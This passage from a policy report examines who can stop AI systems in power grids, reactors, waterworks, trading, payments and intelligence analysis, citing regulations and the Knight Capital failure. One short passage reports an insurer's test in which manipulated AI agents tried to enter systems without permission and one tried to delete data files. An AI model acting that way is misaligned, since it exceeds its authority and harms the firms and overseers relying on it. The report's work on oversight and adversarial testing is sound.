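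NERC's *Transmission Operations* is the standard closest to stop authority. It requires each company that runs part of the transmission grid to keep its area reliable, either by acting directly or by instructing others. Generating companies and local distributors must obey those instructions unless doing so is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. The current text has applied in Ontario since 1 April 2024, according to IESO's *Ontario Enforcement Dates for NERC Reliability Standards and NPCC Criteria*, and slides hosted by the compliance firm Certrec give the same date for NERC's own enforcement.

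Those exceptions do not cover cases where an automated system's output conflicts with the instruction. A wind farm operator that lets an AI set the farm's output must therefore be able to overrule the AI when the grid company issues an instruction, even though the standard does not mention AI. The instruction has to come from a person, because NERC's glossary defines it as a command by operating personnel.

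NERC also requires grid companies to give their control-room staff the authority to approve planned outages and maintenance of control and monitoring equipment. If an AI tool is part of that equipment, the supplier needs their approval to take it offline for an update. But the authority to refuse an interruption does not give an employee the right to switch the AI off quickly. The company's general duty to act supports her in doing so, but the standard does not spell out a personal right. A grid company would be wise to put that right in writing.

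Other requirements limit how long a grid company can manage without its tools. It must ensure that someone assesses the state of its grid at least once every 30 minutes. If an AI tool that performs this assessment fails, the fallback has to produce a new one within the same 30 minutes. The company must also test the backup for its control centre's data links at least every 90 days, and begin repairs within two hours if the test fails. A separate NERC standard requires a plan for restoring full function within two hours of losing a control centre, and the company has to rehearse that plan every year. Designers of an AI fallback can work to these limits, although none was written with AI in mind.

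NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* requires anyone in a real-time post that controls the grid to hold a valid NERC certificate. Certification requires competence in areas such as emergency operations, voltage and protection. An uncertified person may do the work only under the direct supervision of a certified person at the same post, who keeps "ultimate responsibility" for it. NERC treats any failure to staff a post this way as a severe violation and has no lower grade for it.

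An AI cannot hold a certificate, so it cannot replace the certified person, but the standard does not prevent it from doing much of that person's work. A company could comply fully while its certified employee watches software run the grid, and certification does not test whether that employee could take over. The loss of manual skill is a separate problem. The industry's published plans are more modest so far. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, describes systems that give staff recommendations and leave the decisions to them.

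NERC's mandatory cybersecurity standards do not deal with AI either. A commentator on Energy Central notes that almost all of them predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes one consequence. Utilities must keep a baseline record of the software and settings on important grid computers and control any changes to it. But a supplier can update the model behind an AI tool and alter the tool's behaviour without changing anything in that baseline. Control-room staff may then be supervising a different system from the one they tested. A contract can close this gap by requiring the supplier to give notice of every model change and giving the utility the right to refuse it.

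In 2026, NERC's formal standards work on AI has mostly concerned data centres as customers of the grid. In July, FERC ordered NERC to write mandatory reliability standards for data centres and other large computing loads (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center*). NERC had submitted a proposal by December (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The standards address what happens to the grid when a huge load suddenly drops off it, and do not cover stopping an AI in a control room.

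NERC and its regional bodies have so far treated AI in operations as a subject for briefings. RTO Insider's *NERC ‘Leaning into AI’ for Online Assistance* (2025) covered NERC's own plans to use AI. In a March talk, Texas RE (2026), the regional body for Texas, presented examples of AI in grid operations and ways to reduce the risks. State regulators may act sooner. Utility Dive reported in September 2026 that New York had audited its utilities' use of AI and found a risk in their "growing dependency" on it.

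### Reactors

The main nuclear regulators in North America and Britain have neither banned AI from reactor control nor created a separate route for approving it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applies rules that it wrote for people and conventional instruments. Only licensed staff may work a reactor's controls, and one of them must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running. In an emergency, a licensed senior operator may approve a departure from the plant's licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it. Reactors have long used conventional automatic controls under these rules, so the rules do not in themselves exclude an AI controller, but a licensed person would have to be there with it.

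The requirements are stricter for the system that shuts a reactor down. Under the NRC's design criteria, it must be separate enough from the ordinary controls to survive their failure, and it must fall into a safe state if it loses power. The NRC's regulations also incorporate an engineering standard, IEEE 603, which requires that staff be able to start a protective action by hand and that the action, once started, run to completion. Staff who have the right to stop an AI controller must therefore still let an emergency shutdown finish.

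In September 2024, the NRC and its Canadian and British counterparts jointly published a paper on AI in nuclear applications. It recommends considering both how much autonomy a system has and how serious its failure would be. By that measure, a program that searches maintenance records needs far less scrutiny than one that moves control rods. The paper creates no requirements. In Britain, the company that runs the plant has to make its own case that a design is safe, which would be hard to do for a learned model whose failure rate nobody can state.

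Nuclear plants have begun using AI for low-risk tasks, such as searching technical documents with generative AI at the Diablo Canyon plant in California. The American rules described here may be changing, because Executive Order 14300 of May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final versions by November 2026. Anyone planning an AI control function should check the current text of each rule.

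### Waterworks

American water utilities have no counterpart to NERC, and the binding rules that affect their automation come from several sources. The Safe Drinking Water Act, as amended in 2018, requires every community water system that serves more than 3,300 people to assess its risks and resilience every five years and to prepare or revise an emergency response plan within six months of each assessment. The assessment must cover computers and other automated systems, which would include an AI that runs pumps. Systems with fewer than 50,000 customers have until the end of December 2026 to certify their latest plans to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

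The Act asks utilities to consider malevolent acts and natural hazards. A utility could meet that requirement by planning for hackers and floods, without planning for errors made by its own AI. In March 2023, the EPA tried to strengthen oversight by telling states to include cybersecurity in their regular inspections of water systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, a federal appeals court suspended the measure, and the EPA withdrew it that October.

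The staffing rules are closer to stop authority. States run certification programmes for waterworks staff under federal guidelines from 1999, and lose part of their federal water funding if they don't. The guidelines call for certifying people who make process control decisions that affect public health, and for having a certified person available on every shift. They are written as if people make all of those decisions, but an AI that sets pump speeds or chlorine doses makes some of them itself. A cautious utility would therefore name a certified employee who is responsible for the AI's settings and can switch it off.

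At least one water quality rule specifies a manual fallback. Larger plants that treat river or lake water must continuously measure the disinfectant in the water they send out. If the instrument fails, staff may instead take samples by hand every four hours for up to five working days. An AI that relies on the instrument would also lose its readings, so the utility needs enough people on shift to take the samples and adjust the disinfectant dose themselves.

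In November 2023, attackers took over a controller at one of the booster stations run by the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. An alarm sounded, and staff shut down the automated system and ran the pumps manually. The attack did not involve AI, but a station under AI control would also need an alarm that still works when the controller does not, and staff who know how to run the pumps manually.

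European rules put more weight on keeping the service running. The EU's NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity covers drinking water and wastewater companies above a certain size, and requires them to take measures for business continuity and crisis management. In England, water companies must be able to provide at least 10 litres per person per day by means such as bottles or tankers when the piped supply fails. If a control system fails, tankers protect customers from the worst result, but no utility could supply a city that way for long.

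### Safety systems outside the AI's reach

Industrial plants already protect against controllers that nobody fully trusts by adding a separate system that detects one dangerous condition and responds to it regardless of what the main controller is doing. The general international standard for such systems is IEC 61508, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process industries such as chemicals. In a typical arrangement, a dedicated sensor sends pressure readings to a small dedicated processor, which closes a valve or cuts power to a motor when the pressure passes a fixed limit. An AI in the main controller can choose any setting below that limit, but it cannot change the limit or hold the valve open as long as engineers have given it no access to the safety system.

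The standards grade protection by safety integrity level (SIL). For a function that has to act no more than once a year, SIL 1 means that it fails between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 of the times it is needed. SIL 2 means between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and each further level, up to SIL 4, lowers the range by another factor of ten.

The safety integrity level (SIL) that a plant's safety system needs depends partly on how often the plant's controller makes a dangerous mistake. IEC 61511 does not let engineers assume that an ordinary controller makes one less than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. Suppose that a utility will accept one burst main from this cause in 1,000 years. Its safety system may then fail in about one of every 88 dangerous events, which falls within SIL 1. If an AI controller gave one dangerous command a year instead, the safety system could fail in only one of every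 1,000 events, at the most demanding end of SIL 2. An operator can therefore use a safety system to guard against an unpredictable AI controller, but it may have to buy a more reliable safety system first.

Putting the AI inside the safety system is much harder. Engineers certify conventional safety software largely by how they developed it. They write down each requirement, trace it to a piece of code and test that code. A learned model has no piece of code that corresponds to a requirement such as "close the valve above ten bar". Its behaviour comes from training data and can change when conditions at the plant no longer resemble that data. CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre warn that AI systems may not meet the safety standards for critical infrastructure, and they consider it unclear whether tools for explaining AI decisions are good enough for industrial plants.

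Testing alone cannot supply the missing evidence of safety. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours, engineers need about 300,000 hours of operation without a dangerous failure, or 34 years for one machine. A hundred identical machines could do it in about four months, but only if they faced the full range of conditions that matter. Engineers would have to start again after retraining the model.

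IEC 61508 covers AI only briefly. The 2010 edition lists the use of AI to correct faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. A 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes. The first contains systems simple enough for the existing safety standards. For the second, engineers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk sufficiently, and for the third they cannot. A small model with a few inputs might qualify for the first or second class, but a large language model is very unlikely to.

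These standards are binding only where a law or contract gives them force. American rules on hazardous chemicals require plants to follow generally accepted good engineering practice, and OSHA has accepted the American version of IEC 61511 as an example of it. The EPA's version of these rules covers waterworks that keep more than 2,500 pounds of chlorine gas. A pumping station without hazardous chemicals may have no legal duty to apply the standards, but their method is still a sound way to decide how much to trust an AI.

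### The pumping system at three levels of control

In the water utility example, the AI has bounded control of the pumps. The utility could also give it less power, or more.

| | Advice only | Bounded control | Full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI changes | Nothing; staff enter the settings | Pump speeds within fixed limits | Speeds, starts, shutdowns and the limits |
| How staff stop it | They disregard it | They cut its link to the pump controller | They cut the link and take over every pump |
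| What runs afterwards | The existing controls, unchanged | Older automation that follows tank levels | The older automation, if the utility has kept it; otherwise staff |
| Fit with the joint guidance | Good; data can flow out of the plant only | Acceptable with thresholds and points for intervention | Poor, unless a person approves important actions |

Limiting the AI to advice is the easiest arrangement to justify. The AI needs no access to the plant, and certified staff still make the process decisions. Most errors would also take time to do damage. For example, if the plan lets the tanks run too low before the morning peak, staff have much of the night to notice. The main danger is that staff stop checking plans that have been right for months. A simple independent rule, such as a minimum tank level for each hour, would catch the worst mistakes even if staff stopped checking.

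Under bounded control, the utility should put the limits in the pump's own drive or in a separate controller that the AI cannot write to. If they are settings inside the AI product, one fault or update can remove them and make the AI misbehave at the same time. Keeping them separate also strengthens the utility's position under the EU AI Act. Limits on individual pumps are not enough, because six pumps at their permitted maximum may put too much pressure on a district, and an AI that stays within its permitted range can still drain a tank slowly. The utility therefore also needs limits on results, such as the pressure at a few vulnerable points and the level in each tank, measured by sensors that do not depend on the AI.

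A stop button that cuts power to the pumps would be the wrong protection for this plant, because a running pump that suddenly loses power can send the same kind of pressure wave down the main as a bad speed command. Water engineers prepare for power cuts with surge tanks and relief valves, which work just as well against pressure waves caused by an AI. When staff disconnect the AI, the older automation should take over at the pumps' current speed and move gradually to its own setting, because a sudden change may burst the pipe.

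A utility that wants to give an AI full control needs a fallback for everything the AI does, including starting and stopping pumps that staff may not have operated for a year. It must also explain how certified staff remain in charge of the process. If the AI can change its own limits, those limits no longer count as protection, so the separate safety equipment must be able to handle any command the AI could give.

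The benefits of full control are unlikely to justify it for most utilities. Much of the saving in a pumping system comes from pumping when electricity is cheap, which is already possible with an advisory plan, and bounded control can add most of the savings from efficient pump speeds. Full control mainly adds savings in staff time. Before choosing it, a utility should repeat the first step of the joint guidance, comparing full control with bounded control.

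## Banks, trading and payments

The law already explicitly requires securities trading firms to control their automated trading systems. Regulators wrote the main rules for ordinary trading programs, years before language models were used in trading, but the rules apply to any algorithm, including AI. Elsewhere in banking, including payments, supervisors rely mostly on guidance and on a general duty to run a bank safely.

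### The duty to stop a trading algorithm

The EU's rule is Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018. It covers firms, including banks, that use a computer to set details of an order, such as its timing, price or size, with little or no human involvement. An AI agent that places trades by itself fits that description. The closest American rule is the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, from 2010. It covers brokers and dealers that send securities orders directly to an exchange or similar trading system, or that let their clients do so.

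| | EU Regulation 2017/589 | SEC Rule 15c3-5 |
|---|---|---|
| What the firm must be able to stop | Any or all of its unexecuted orders, on any or all trading venues, immediately | Orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have a wrong price or size, or look like duplicates, before they reach the market |
| Who watches or controls | The trader in charge of the algorithm, and risk staff who do not report to that trader | The broker, which must normally keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control |
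| How fast information must come | Alerts within five seconds of the event | Trade reports to surveillance staff immediately after execution |
| Who answers for the controls | Risk staff write a yearly validation report; senior management approves it | The chief executive certifies the controls every year |

The EU calls its requirement "kill functionality". A firm must know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is behind each order. Otherwise, it could stop one faulty program only by stopping all of them. The regulation does not specify who decides to cancel orders, but compliance staff must either have access to the kill function or be in constant direct contact with someone who does. Regulators and exchanges must also be able to reach the monitoring staff at any time, and the firm must test its contact arrangements periodically.

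Some of the required stops are automatic. The firm's systems must block orders that are too large or priced outside a set range. A throttle must count how often a strategy has run and, after a set number of repeats, disable the trading system until a designated employee turns it back on. The firm also needs a plan for shutting an algorithm down without disrupting the market, and for managing the orders and holdings it leaves behind. This makes the regulation more complete than Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers bringing a system to a safe state but not what happens afterwards.

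The SEC's rule focuses on keeping bad orders out of the market. It does not mention a kill switch, and a broker can meet it with limits that reject orders one by one. It covers only securities, so it does not apply to an agent that trades currencies or futures.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A fault in Knight Capital's order router, which was ordinary software without AI, cost the firm more than $460 million in one morning. Knight was then one of the largest dealers in American shares. The SEC described the events in an October 2013 order, its first enforcement of the market access rule.

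Knight's router split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to the market. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when a parent order was complete, and did not retest the function. In July 2012, Knight's programmers wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for retail orders. They intended it to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed the omission.

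The first warnings came at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived.

Once trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete. Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others.

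The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of the fault, or about $850,000 in the five seconds the EU allows for an alert. These figures are rough because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions.

Knight had no written procedures for responding to such an incident. Its technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. The old Power Peg code was still on those servers, so new orders began to trigger it there too.

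Knight also had a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained trades were piling up, but it had not linked the limit to any control that could block orders. The tool its staff used to watch the firm's positions raised no automatic alerts, so they had to notice problems themselves. Knight paid a $12 million penalty and survived only because a group of investors put in $400 million within days.

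A kill function that only cancels unexecuted orders would not have saved Knight, because its orders were executing at more than a thousand a second and new ones kept coming. Knight needed a control that stopped new orders from being sent, such as the EU's throttle or a capital limit that actually blocked orders. With an AI agent, too, staff should withdraw its market access before cancelling its remaining orders, because an agent that still has access can place them again.

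The failed repair is also a reason to stop the whole system before looking for the fault. At Knight, the previous version contained the fault, so going back to it was less safe than it seemed. A bank that responds to a misbehaving agent by restoring last month's model could make the same mistake unless it has tested that model with the agent's current tools and permissions.

### American model guidance leaves agents out

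Banks use models for much more than trading, and American supervisors have long had guidance on how to manage them. The latest version is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which the Federal Reserve issued with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April 2026. It replaced the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The regulators describe testing a model before use, having independent experts challenge it, and monitoring it for signs that it no longer works as expected.

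The document excludes generative and agentic AI in a footnote, which describes them as "novel and rapidly evolving". But the same footnote says banks should use their existing risk management and governance practices to guide the controls on any tool the document does not cover. In another footnote, the Federal Reserve and its partners reserve the right to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk.

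A bank's use of AI agents remains subject to the general law on bank safety, which requires internal controls suited to the bank's size and activities. A bank that let an agent pay out large sums with no working way to stop it would have trouble defending that as sound practice, though how much trouble depends on the definition of "unsafe or unsound". In October 2025, two of the three regulators proposed to narrow that term mainly to practices likely to cause material financial harm, so a bank would need to check which definition is now in force. Rules on particular activities, such as money laundering checks and consumer payments, also apply whether or not AI does the work.

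SR 26-2 may cover only part of a system. The trading and payments agent in the bank example might use a language model to plan its work, a statistical model to forecast prices, and a fixed list of rules to decide which payments need approval. SR 26-2 covers the price forecaster. It excludes the language model because that is generative, and the payment rules because the regulators' definition of a "model" excludes rule-based software with no statistical or economic theory behind it. The bank could therefore fully validate the forecaster without anyone having examined the agent's ability to send money.

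### What OCC examiners may look at

The OCC's framework of 4 November 2026 is meant to help examiners with the systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. It sets no expectations for banks and covers 16 subjects, from the permitted use of a system to internal audit. The OCC tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks do not have to set a separate limit on how much AI risk they will accept. For example, an agent might send a payment to the wrong account, and the bank should manage that risk with its other operational risks.

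For uses with serious consequences, the OCC mentions tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight, more independent validation and stronger recovery plans. It suggests sorting systems into risk tiers by their potential consequences, how much power to act the bank has given them, and the degree of human oversight.

This sorting method suits stop authority well because it starts from what the system can do. Counting human oversight as a criterion is more doubtful, since a bank might lower a system's tier by adding a reviewer who approves everything. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act, human review doesn't affect a system's classification, which avoids this problem. A bank using the OCC's method could likewise rate the system as if it had no human oversight, then decide what oversight it needs.

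One of the 16 subjects is human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, and another is resilience. An examiner could therefore reasonably ask a bank to show how it would switch off an AI agent and who would then do the agent's work. A poor answer would not break any rule, but it could affect the examiner's view of the bank's ordinary risk management.

### The case for restraint and the case against

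The American Bankers Association welcomed SR 26-2 because it leaves room for responsible innovation, according to American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. The commentary partly supports this view. The 2011 guidance was written for predictable statistical models, and banks that tried to apply it rigidly to language models faced uncertainty that slowed even careful projects. If regulators had written a detailed rule on agents in early 2026, it might also have been out of date by the end of the year.

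Supervisors could also point to banks' own caution, since there is less need for an emergency rule if few AI agents can move money. According to the law firm Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), the OCC's spring 2026 report supported banks' "measured approach" to generative and agentic AI, in which people were kept in the workflow and most uses were in productivity and customer experience.

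The American Banker commentary objects that the regulators removed one framework without replacing it. It also questions how much the label "guidance" matters. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the 2011 guidance was legally a "rule" for the purposes of congressional review. The commentary predicts that examiners will keep asking about the excluded systems.

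Certavixx Technologies' *Response to Consultation*, a vendor's submission to an international consultation, describes how model risk staff, the cybersecurity team and the people who manage suppliers can each see only one component of an agent, leaving nobody accountable for the power of the whole system. The company has a commercial interest in more assurance work, but the example of the price forecaster and the payment rules suggests that it is right about this gap in accountability. It proposes that banks assess the whole system, including its tools, its permissions and the points where people make decisions.

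Certavixx Technologies also objects to offering controls as a menu, because a bank might use strength in one area to excuse weakness in another. It wants a few minimum requirements that nothing else can offset, and gives a tested emergency stop as an example. This is the critics' most useful proposal. Supervisors could require a tested stop without prescribing how to build it, so the rule would not need rewriting whenever the technology changed. Restraint in setting requirements is easier to defend for an assistant that drafts memos than for an agent with access to a payment system.

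### Brokers and the Financial Stability Board

American brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry body that the SEC supervises. In *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, FINRA tells firms that its existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. Rule 3110, for example, requires a supervisory system reasonably designed for the firm's business. Among the risks of AI agents, FINRA lists acting without human approval or beyond the user's intended authority. It suggests that firms consider where to put a human in the loop and how to track and restrict what agents do.

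These are suggestions. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert's account of conversations with member firms, also creates no new requirements, but it lists trade execution agents among the types of agent that firms are beginning to explore. These systems study the market, devise a strategy and carry out the trades, with varying degrees of human oversight. When a broker sends such an agent's orders to a stock exchange, the broker is bound by the market access rule.

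FINRA already requires people at member firms to register as securities traders, which involves an exam, if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying an algorithmic strategy for shares. A firm that builds a trading agent should identify who holds that responsibility. This is harder if the agent writes its own strategies, but an examiner is unlikely to accept that nobody does.

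The most specific official advice on stopping a financial agent comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities and cannot bind anyone. The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), its consultation draft of 10 June, describes a kill switch as a range of mechanisms. At one end is complete shutdown, and towards the other is a gradual handover in which the system loses autonomy as people take over. For agents that carry out transactions, the draft lists several controls:

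- approval by a person, or by two people, above a certain value;
- no direct access to payment systems, so that a person has to execute each payment;
- a record of every transaction the agent makes;
- checks on whether the people who approve its actions ever refuse.

The final version followed on 15 October. It contains 12 voluntary practices, including one on human oversight, that firms can adapt to their size and risks, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026). In one case study, a large life insurance company found in testing that people could manipulate its AI agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. The company discovered this before the agents could do any damage, which is a good reason to include hostile instructions in tests.

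The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between the two versions. It now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, as The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026) reports. The June draft had suggested adapting staff policies to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The FSB dropped that idea and warned instead that AI reasons differently from people and may interpret its goals in unexpected ways, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (2026). The change makes sense for stop authority, because a manager can expect a suspended employee to understand the order but has to stop an agent by removing its access.

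The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA, 2026), which represents large financial firms, asked the FSB to keep to principles and avoid prescriptive rules. In *Response to Consultation*, Stephen T, an individual with experience of fraud prevention, wanted a time limit for fully deactivating an agent, the withdrawal of all its credentials, and regular drills. A bank can adopt these three measures without waiting for a supervisor, and it would learn more about its kill switch from them than from a policy document.

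The OCC uses "human on the loop" to mean a person who actively monitors the system, while the FSB draft uses it to mean a person who intervenes periodically or only when necessary, for example when the system reports low confidence. An international bank could therefore have an arrangement in one office that meets the FSB's definition but would fall short of the OCC's in another. Its internal policy should specify what the person does, how often, and with which controls.

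### Britain and Asia

Britain kept its own version of the EU's trading rules after leaving the EU, so kill functionality is still legally required there. British firms must also confirm at least once a year that the people who approve or monitor their trading algorithms are fit for the job. For other AI, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has relied on existing rules, including those that make named senior managers responsible for each part of a firm.

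The Bank of England's guidance on model risk, in force since May 2024, applies to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. It covers AI models, with no exclusion like the one in SR 26-2. Separate rules on operational resilience require banks to identify their important services and keep disruption to each within a limit they have set. A bank that depends on an agent for payments would need a fallback that works within that limit. In January 2026, a parliamentary committee criticised the British authorities' "wait-and-see" approach to AI and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year.

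Hong Kong's securities regulator expects firms that trade electronically to be able to immediately stop a system from sending orders and to cancel the orders already in the market. Knight needed to be able to do both. The code of conduct that sets this expectation is not law, but the regulator can discipline firms that depart from it. Its 2024 circular on language models treats investment advice as a high-risk use and calls for a person to review the output before a client sees it. That same year, Hong Kong's banking regulator told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stages of using generative AI with customers.

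In 2025, India's securities regulator required stock exchanges to have a kill switch that can stop orders from any single registered algorithm. This protects the market even if the broker is slow to respond. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that would cover agents and apply to all financial institutions. Institutions would have a year to adapt after the final version is issued, so a bank in Singapore would need to check whether that year has begun.

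### What the 72% figure shows

Few figures exist on how many banks could stop an AI model, and the best-known one is easy to misread. It comes from an April 2026 survey of 230 American banking professionals by Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and information. American Banker reported it under the headline *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*.

For the original report, the *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026), Wolters Kluwer asked 230 people, "In which area of AI incident response is your institution least prepared?" and offered four answers. Reporting AI failures to regulators was chosen by 37.83%, and kill-switch protocols by 34.35%. Together these make up the 72%, or 166 people. The rest chose repairing the harm to customers or preparing for hostile attacks.

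Respondents ranked four areas, and a ranking cannot show whether a bank has a kill switch. Someone at a well-prepared bank still had to name a weakest area, and might have chosen a kill switch that works but needs more practice. Someone at a bank with no kill switch might have chosen regulatory reporting because it was even worse. The true share of banks without a kill switch could therefore be lower or higher than 34%. The figures also count people, several of whom may work for the same bank.

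In its press release of 28 May, Wolters Kluwer (2026) described the 34.35% as the share of respondents who said that kill-switch protocols "aren't in place", which the survey had not asked. The headline then combined both answers and presented them as a share of banks. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off Bank AI* correctly reports the result as the two areas in which respondents felt least prepared.

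The survey does show that bankers worry more about stopping and reporting an AI failure than about the other two tasks. Together, those two answers received more than the roughly half of the votes expected if bankers had chosen at random. Wolters Kluwer also writes that regulators will demand these two abilities first when an AI system causes harm. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, as is the American Banker commentary's view that examiners will keep asking. A more useful survey would ask each bank when it last stopped a live model and how many minutes that took.

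### The bank agent's trades

The agent in the bank example places trades and sends payments below a fixed amount, and asks a person about larger ones. If it trades shares or bonds on European venues, all of Regulation 2017/589 applies, whether the software is a language model or a simple formula. The bank must be able to cancel the agent's orders on every venue without affecting its human traders' orders. Staff must monitor the agent whenever it trades. In the United States, the duty falls on the broker that connects the agent to the market. That broker may be a separate company in the same group, and it can block the agent's orders even if the bank's staff have not noticed a problem.

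The fixed amount per trade is weak protection because small orders can do great damage when repeated, as happened with only 212 small orders from Knight's customers. The bank therefore also needs limits on the agent's total holdings, its losses and the number of orders it sends per minute. These limits belong in a separate system that the agent cannot change, just as a water company keeps its pressure limits outside the AI that runs the pumps. The system should block the agent automatically when it reaches a limit, because at Knight's rate of loss, a five-minute call to a manager would have cost about $50 million.

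After the bank stops the agent, a trader, or a simple program that can only reduce holdings, is a better choice than the agent for closing its positions. Letting the agent close them, as the FSB's gradual handover might suggest, would mean trusting its judgment when the bank has most reason to doubt it. The trader needs an up-to-date list of positions from a source other than the agent, and authority to accept a loss. Without that authority, the sale may be delayed for hours while the bank looks for someone to approve it, even if the bank stopped the agent in seconds.

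Corporate Compliance Insights argues that the power to switch off a bank's AI should belong to a named individual before anything goes wrong, because a committee tends to stall when speed matters. For a trading agent, that means a named person on every shift. The EU also requires compliance staff to have access to the kill function, or a direct line to someone who does, which provides a second way to stop the agent.

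### The bank agent's payments

No rule like the EU's kill functionality requirement covers the agent's payments. The bank has to follow its general duties and, in the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires continuity plans for the technology behind critical services.

Payments are also harder to stop than trading orders. An unexecuted order can wait on an exchange for hours, but an instant payment in euros must reach the recipient within ten seconds. Payment systems set a point after which the sender cannot withdraw a payment, and the bank can then only ask for the money back. Staff need to stop a payment before it is released, so the agent should put its payments in a queue that the bank's own system controls. Delaying non-urgent payments by even a few minutes would give staff time to stop them.

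A limit on each payment, like a limit on each trade, does not limit the total. An agent that may send up to €10,000 without approval and makes one payment a second could send €36 million in an hour. The bank needs to cap the total per hour, and also the total to each recipient so that the agent cannot split a large payment into small ones. If an existing recipient's account number changes, the bank should treat the recipient as new and require a person's approval, because changing the number is a common way to steal a payment. When a payment needs approval from two people, the agent cannot count as one of them.

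Under the stricter option in the FSB's draft, the agent would have no direct access to the payment system. It would prepare payments, and a person would send them. This adds little work and removes most of the danger when a bank makes a few hundred payments a day, but with tens of thousands, staff would end up approving payments automatically, which the FSB warns against. Caps with a controlled queue would probably protect the bank better at that volume.

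Stopping every payment is also unsafe, because salaries, loan instalments and payments to clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets, have deadlines. A bank that misses a payment to a clearing house may be in default. The fallback therefore starts with a list of the payments that must go out that day and staff who can send them without the agent.

A bank should give its AI agent separate credentials for trading and for payments, with a separate off switch for each. Buyers of shares in New York normally have to pay on the next business day. If one switch disables both functions, staff who stop a run of bad trades in the afternoon also stop the payments due for those trades in the morning.

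## Defence and intelligence analysis

AI systems that support intelligence analysis do harm by misleading readers, so shutting one down protects only people who have not yet read the analysis it helped produce. Anyone with the authority to stop such a system therefore also needs the power to withdraw or correct that analysis, and a way to find the people who received it.

Intelligence agencies struggled to withdraw discredited reports long before they used AI. In May 2002, the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an Iraqi source was a fabricator. People still drafted from his old reports, and his claims about mobile biological weapons facilities went into the national intelligence estimate on Iraq that October and Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. A language model searching an archive that contains such reports could find them in seconds and cite them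 fluently.

The type of error depends on the task. When an AI sorts reports, the worst error is leaving one out, and the analyst has no reason to look for a report she has never seen. She can check a faulty summary against the original if she has a link to it and enough time. A recommendation can be riskier than sorting or summarising, because a busy reader can accept it without forming a view of the evidence.

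### Rules for the finished product

The main American rules on intelligence analysis are Intelligence Community Directives (ICDs), which the Director of National Intelligence issues to the intelligence agencies. They bind staff as a superior's orders do, and no regulator fines an agency for breaching one.

ICD 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), applies to analytic products whatever tools the analyst used. (ODNI is the director's office.) The director approved it again in June 2023, according to the official page *IC Analytic Standards*. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions and judgments, and consider other explanations. They must also explain how a major judgment differs from the previous one on the same topic. For probabilities, they must use one of two fixed sets of terms:

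| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

A summarising model can easily distort the terms analysts use to express probability. An event that analysts call "unlikely" may have a 40% chance of happening. If the model changes "unlikely" to "not expected", a commander may stop preparing for the event.

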